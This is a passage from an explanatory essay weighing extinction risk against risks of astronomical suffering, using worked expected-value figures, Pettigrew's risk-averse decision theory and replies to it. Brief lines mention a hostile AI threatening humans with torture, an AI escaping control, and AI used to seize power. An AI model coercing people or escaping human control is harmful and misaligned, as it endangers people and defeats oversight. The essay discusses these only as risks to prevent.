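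Teaching an AI to care about humans may make it less likely to kill or neglect them, but may also backfire by giving a hostile AI a reason to threaten humans with torture.

This uncertainty can cancel the advantage that suffering risks have in the worked example. With only the constrained future corrected, moving a point from extreme suffering to a good future gains 11, compared with 0.33 for moving a point from extinction to average survival. Suppose a project has a 51 per cent chance of reducing extreme suffering by a tenth of a point and a 49 per cent chance of increasing it by the same amount. Its expected gain is 0.022, which is less than the 0.033 gained by a project that reliably reduces extinction risk by a tenth of a point.

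The same doubt affects work to prevent extinction, though, because that work reliably does good only if survival is good. In the discussion thread, David Mathers said he had no idea which kind of work was better. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide to suffering risks, called this the most honest answer from an impartial point of view.

### Could risk aversion favour extinction?

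So far, each outcome has counted in proportion to its probability. Pettigrew argues that people may reasonably give more weight to the worst outcomes, and that this could make extinction look better than survival.

He gives the example of a birdwatcher who can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. She would see more on average at the second reserve, but it seems perfectly rational to choose the first. A theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak allows for this. It ranks the possible outcomes and gives each one this weight:

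*R*(chance of doing at least this well) − *R*(chance of doing better)

If *R*(*x*) = *x*, the weights are the ordinary probabilities. Pettigrew's main example of moderate risk aversion is *R*(*x*) = *x*<sup>1.5</sup>. For someone with this attitude, an even chance of 100 species or none is worth about 35 species for certain.

In the worked example with only the constrained future corrected, this raises the weight on extreme suffering from 5 to about 7.4 per cent and lowers the weight on a good future from 80 to about 71.6 per cent. The value of survival falls from 33 to about 1.7. If the constrained future were still valued at −50, survival would be worth about −13. Correcting the constrained future can therefore decide whether survival is better than extinction for a moderately cautious person.

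Pettigrew's own model has much smaller probabilities and much higher stakes. In a long happy future, a population of ten billion lives extremely well for a billion years. He values this future at 10¹⁹ and a long miserable one at −10¹⁹. He gives the happy future a probability of one in 100,000, a hundred times that of the miserable one. But with *R* as above, the weights are about 3 in 100 million for the happy future and 15 in 100 million for the miserable one. The worst outcome gets almost five times the weight of the best, so making extinction slightly more likely improves the overall prospect.

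The result does not depend on how likely extinction already is. But if art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, someone with this level of risk aversion would prefer to prevent extinction. The result could also change if part of the money went to improving the future.

Pettigrew extends the argument to people who don't mind risk. He thinks that people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. For example, if a climber has to decide, without consulting the others on her rope, whether to go on up a dangerous slope, she should probably turn back if some of them would rather do so, even if most would go on. Future generations will probably include many cautious people. But Pettigrew does not endorse hastening extinction, and he says he does not know what overall conclusion to draw.

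Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject each part of this argument. They think the climber should turn back because she should not expose others to serious harm without their consent, whatever their attitude to risk. That would also explain why we may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its cash value without asking how they feel about gambling.

They add that our choices affect which people will exist and how cautious they will be. Suppose a couple could have a child now or wait and have a different one. The first child might be very happy or very unhappy, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly be fairly satisfied, but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk implies that they chose wrongly, because a cautious person would have waited and a risk-lover would have taken the gamble.

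Their most practical objection is that even a very cautious person has better options than extinction, such as working to prevent permanent totalitarianism and other things that might make a long future miserable. With both corrections in the worked example, survival is worth −17, so certain extinction would gain 17. But moving one point from extreme suffering to a good future would gain 21 and make survival worth +4.

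Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that anyone could bring about a peaceful extinction, because too many people want children. Any realistic attempt would probably involve violence, and a failed one could leave the survivors in a world more likely to become miserable.

### Why people who prioritize suffering reject causing extinction

When Salter argued that preventing extinction made things worse, Colbourn asked why he did not try to make extinction more likely. Salter replied that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as not lying and not killing people. Michael St Jules added that someone with this view could argue openly against work to prevent extinction without breaking such rules.

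Giving priority to reducing suffering does not remove the duty not to kill. On Knutsson's account, a person who caused extinction would be responsible for a mass killing, and the end of the species would not excuse it. Declining to fund a project that prevents extinction is morally very different from trying to cause extinction.

Human extinction might not end suffering either. The worked example gives extinction a value of 0, but wild animals would probably survive many of the disasters that could kill humanity. Forethought thinks nonhuman life would more likely than not develop a civilization eventually, and that aliens would have about a 50% chance of settling our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. Nobody knows whether they would cause less suffering than our descendants. If humanity survives, it might also be able to prevent suffering elsewhere.

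Another reason is that almost everyone wants humanity to survive. A movement that threatened human survival would lose the trust of the governments and AI developers whose help it needs to prevent the worst outcomes.

These practical reasons would not apply to a painless extinction that was certain to succeed and left no suffering behind. Someone who thinks only the amount of suffering matters has no objection in principle to such an extinction. To reject it, they would have to accept that something else matters too, such as people's right to go on living.

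### Work that serves both aims

People who are unsure how much weight suffering deserves can look for projects that are good on several views. Suppose a project moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to average survival, and a tenth of a point from extreme suffering to a good future. If survival is worth 33, the project gains 0.33 + 1.1, or about 1.4. If a heavier weight on suffering makes survival worth −17, the project gains −0.17 + 2.1, or about 1.9. Both sides should therefore support it, even though they disagree about whether survival is better than extinction.

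Preventing a war between great powers is probably the clearest example. Such a war could kill everyone, but could also bring sadists to power or lead to threats that one side carries out with advanced technology. Knutsson also suggests improving political institutions and keeping cruel people out of power. For those who want to help people now, he proposes helping victims of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences, which could make future wars less rewarding for aggressors.

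In AI, preventing extinction and preventing vast suffering partly overlap as aims. Safety measures that keep a system under human control could prevent both, unless the humans in control are cruel. MacAskill's priorities therefore include preventing people from using AI to seize power. By contrast, stockpiles of protective equipment for a pandemic mainly help people survive and do little to make the future better.

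Legal rights for digital minds might prevent much suffering but conflict with other aims. In a comment on MacAskill's post, Ben West warned that humans could lose power almost immediately if digital minds greatly outnumbered them. Another commenter replied that a world full of happy digital minds could still be good.

If no single project suits everyone, people with different priorities can still cooperate. Developers who care most about survival could add safeguards against the worst failures, such as making sure that an AI that escapes control has no goals that lead it to create suffering minds. In return, people who care most about suffering could support measures that keep humanity alive. With both corrections, lowering extinction risk by one point is a loss of only 0.17 for them. Moving even a hundredth of a point from extreme suffering to a good future is a gain of 0.21, which would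 be enough to make the bargain worthwhile.
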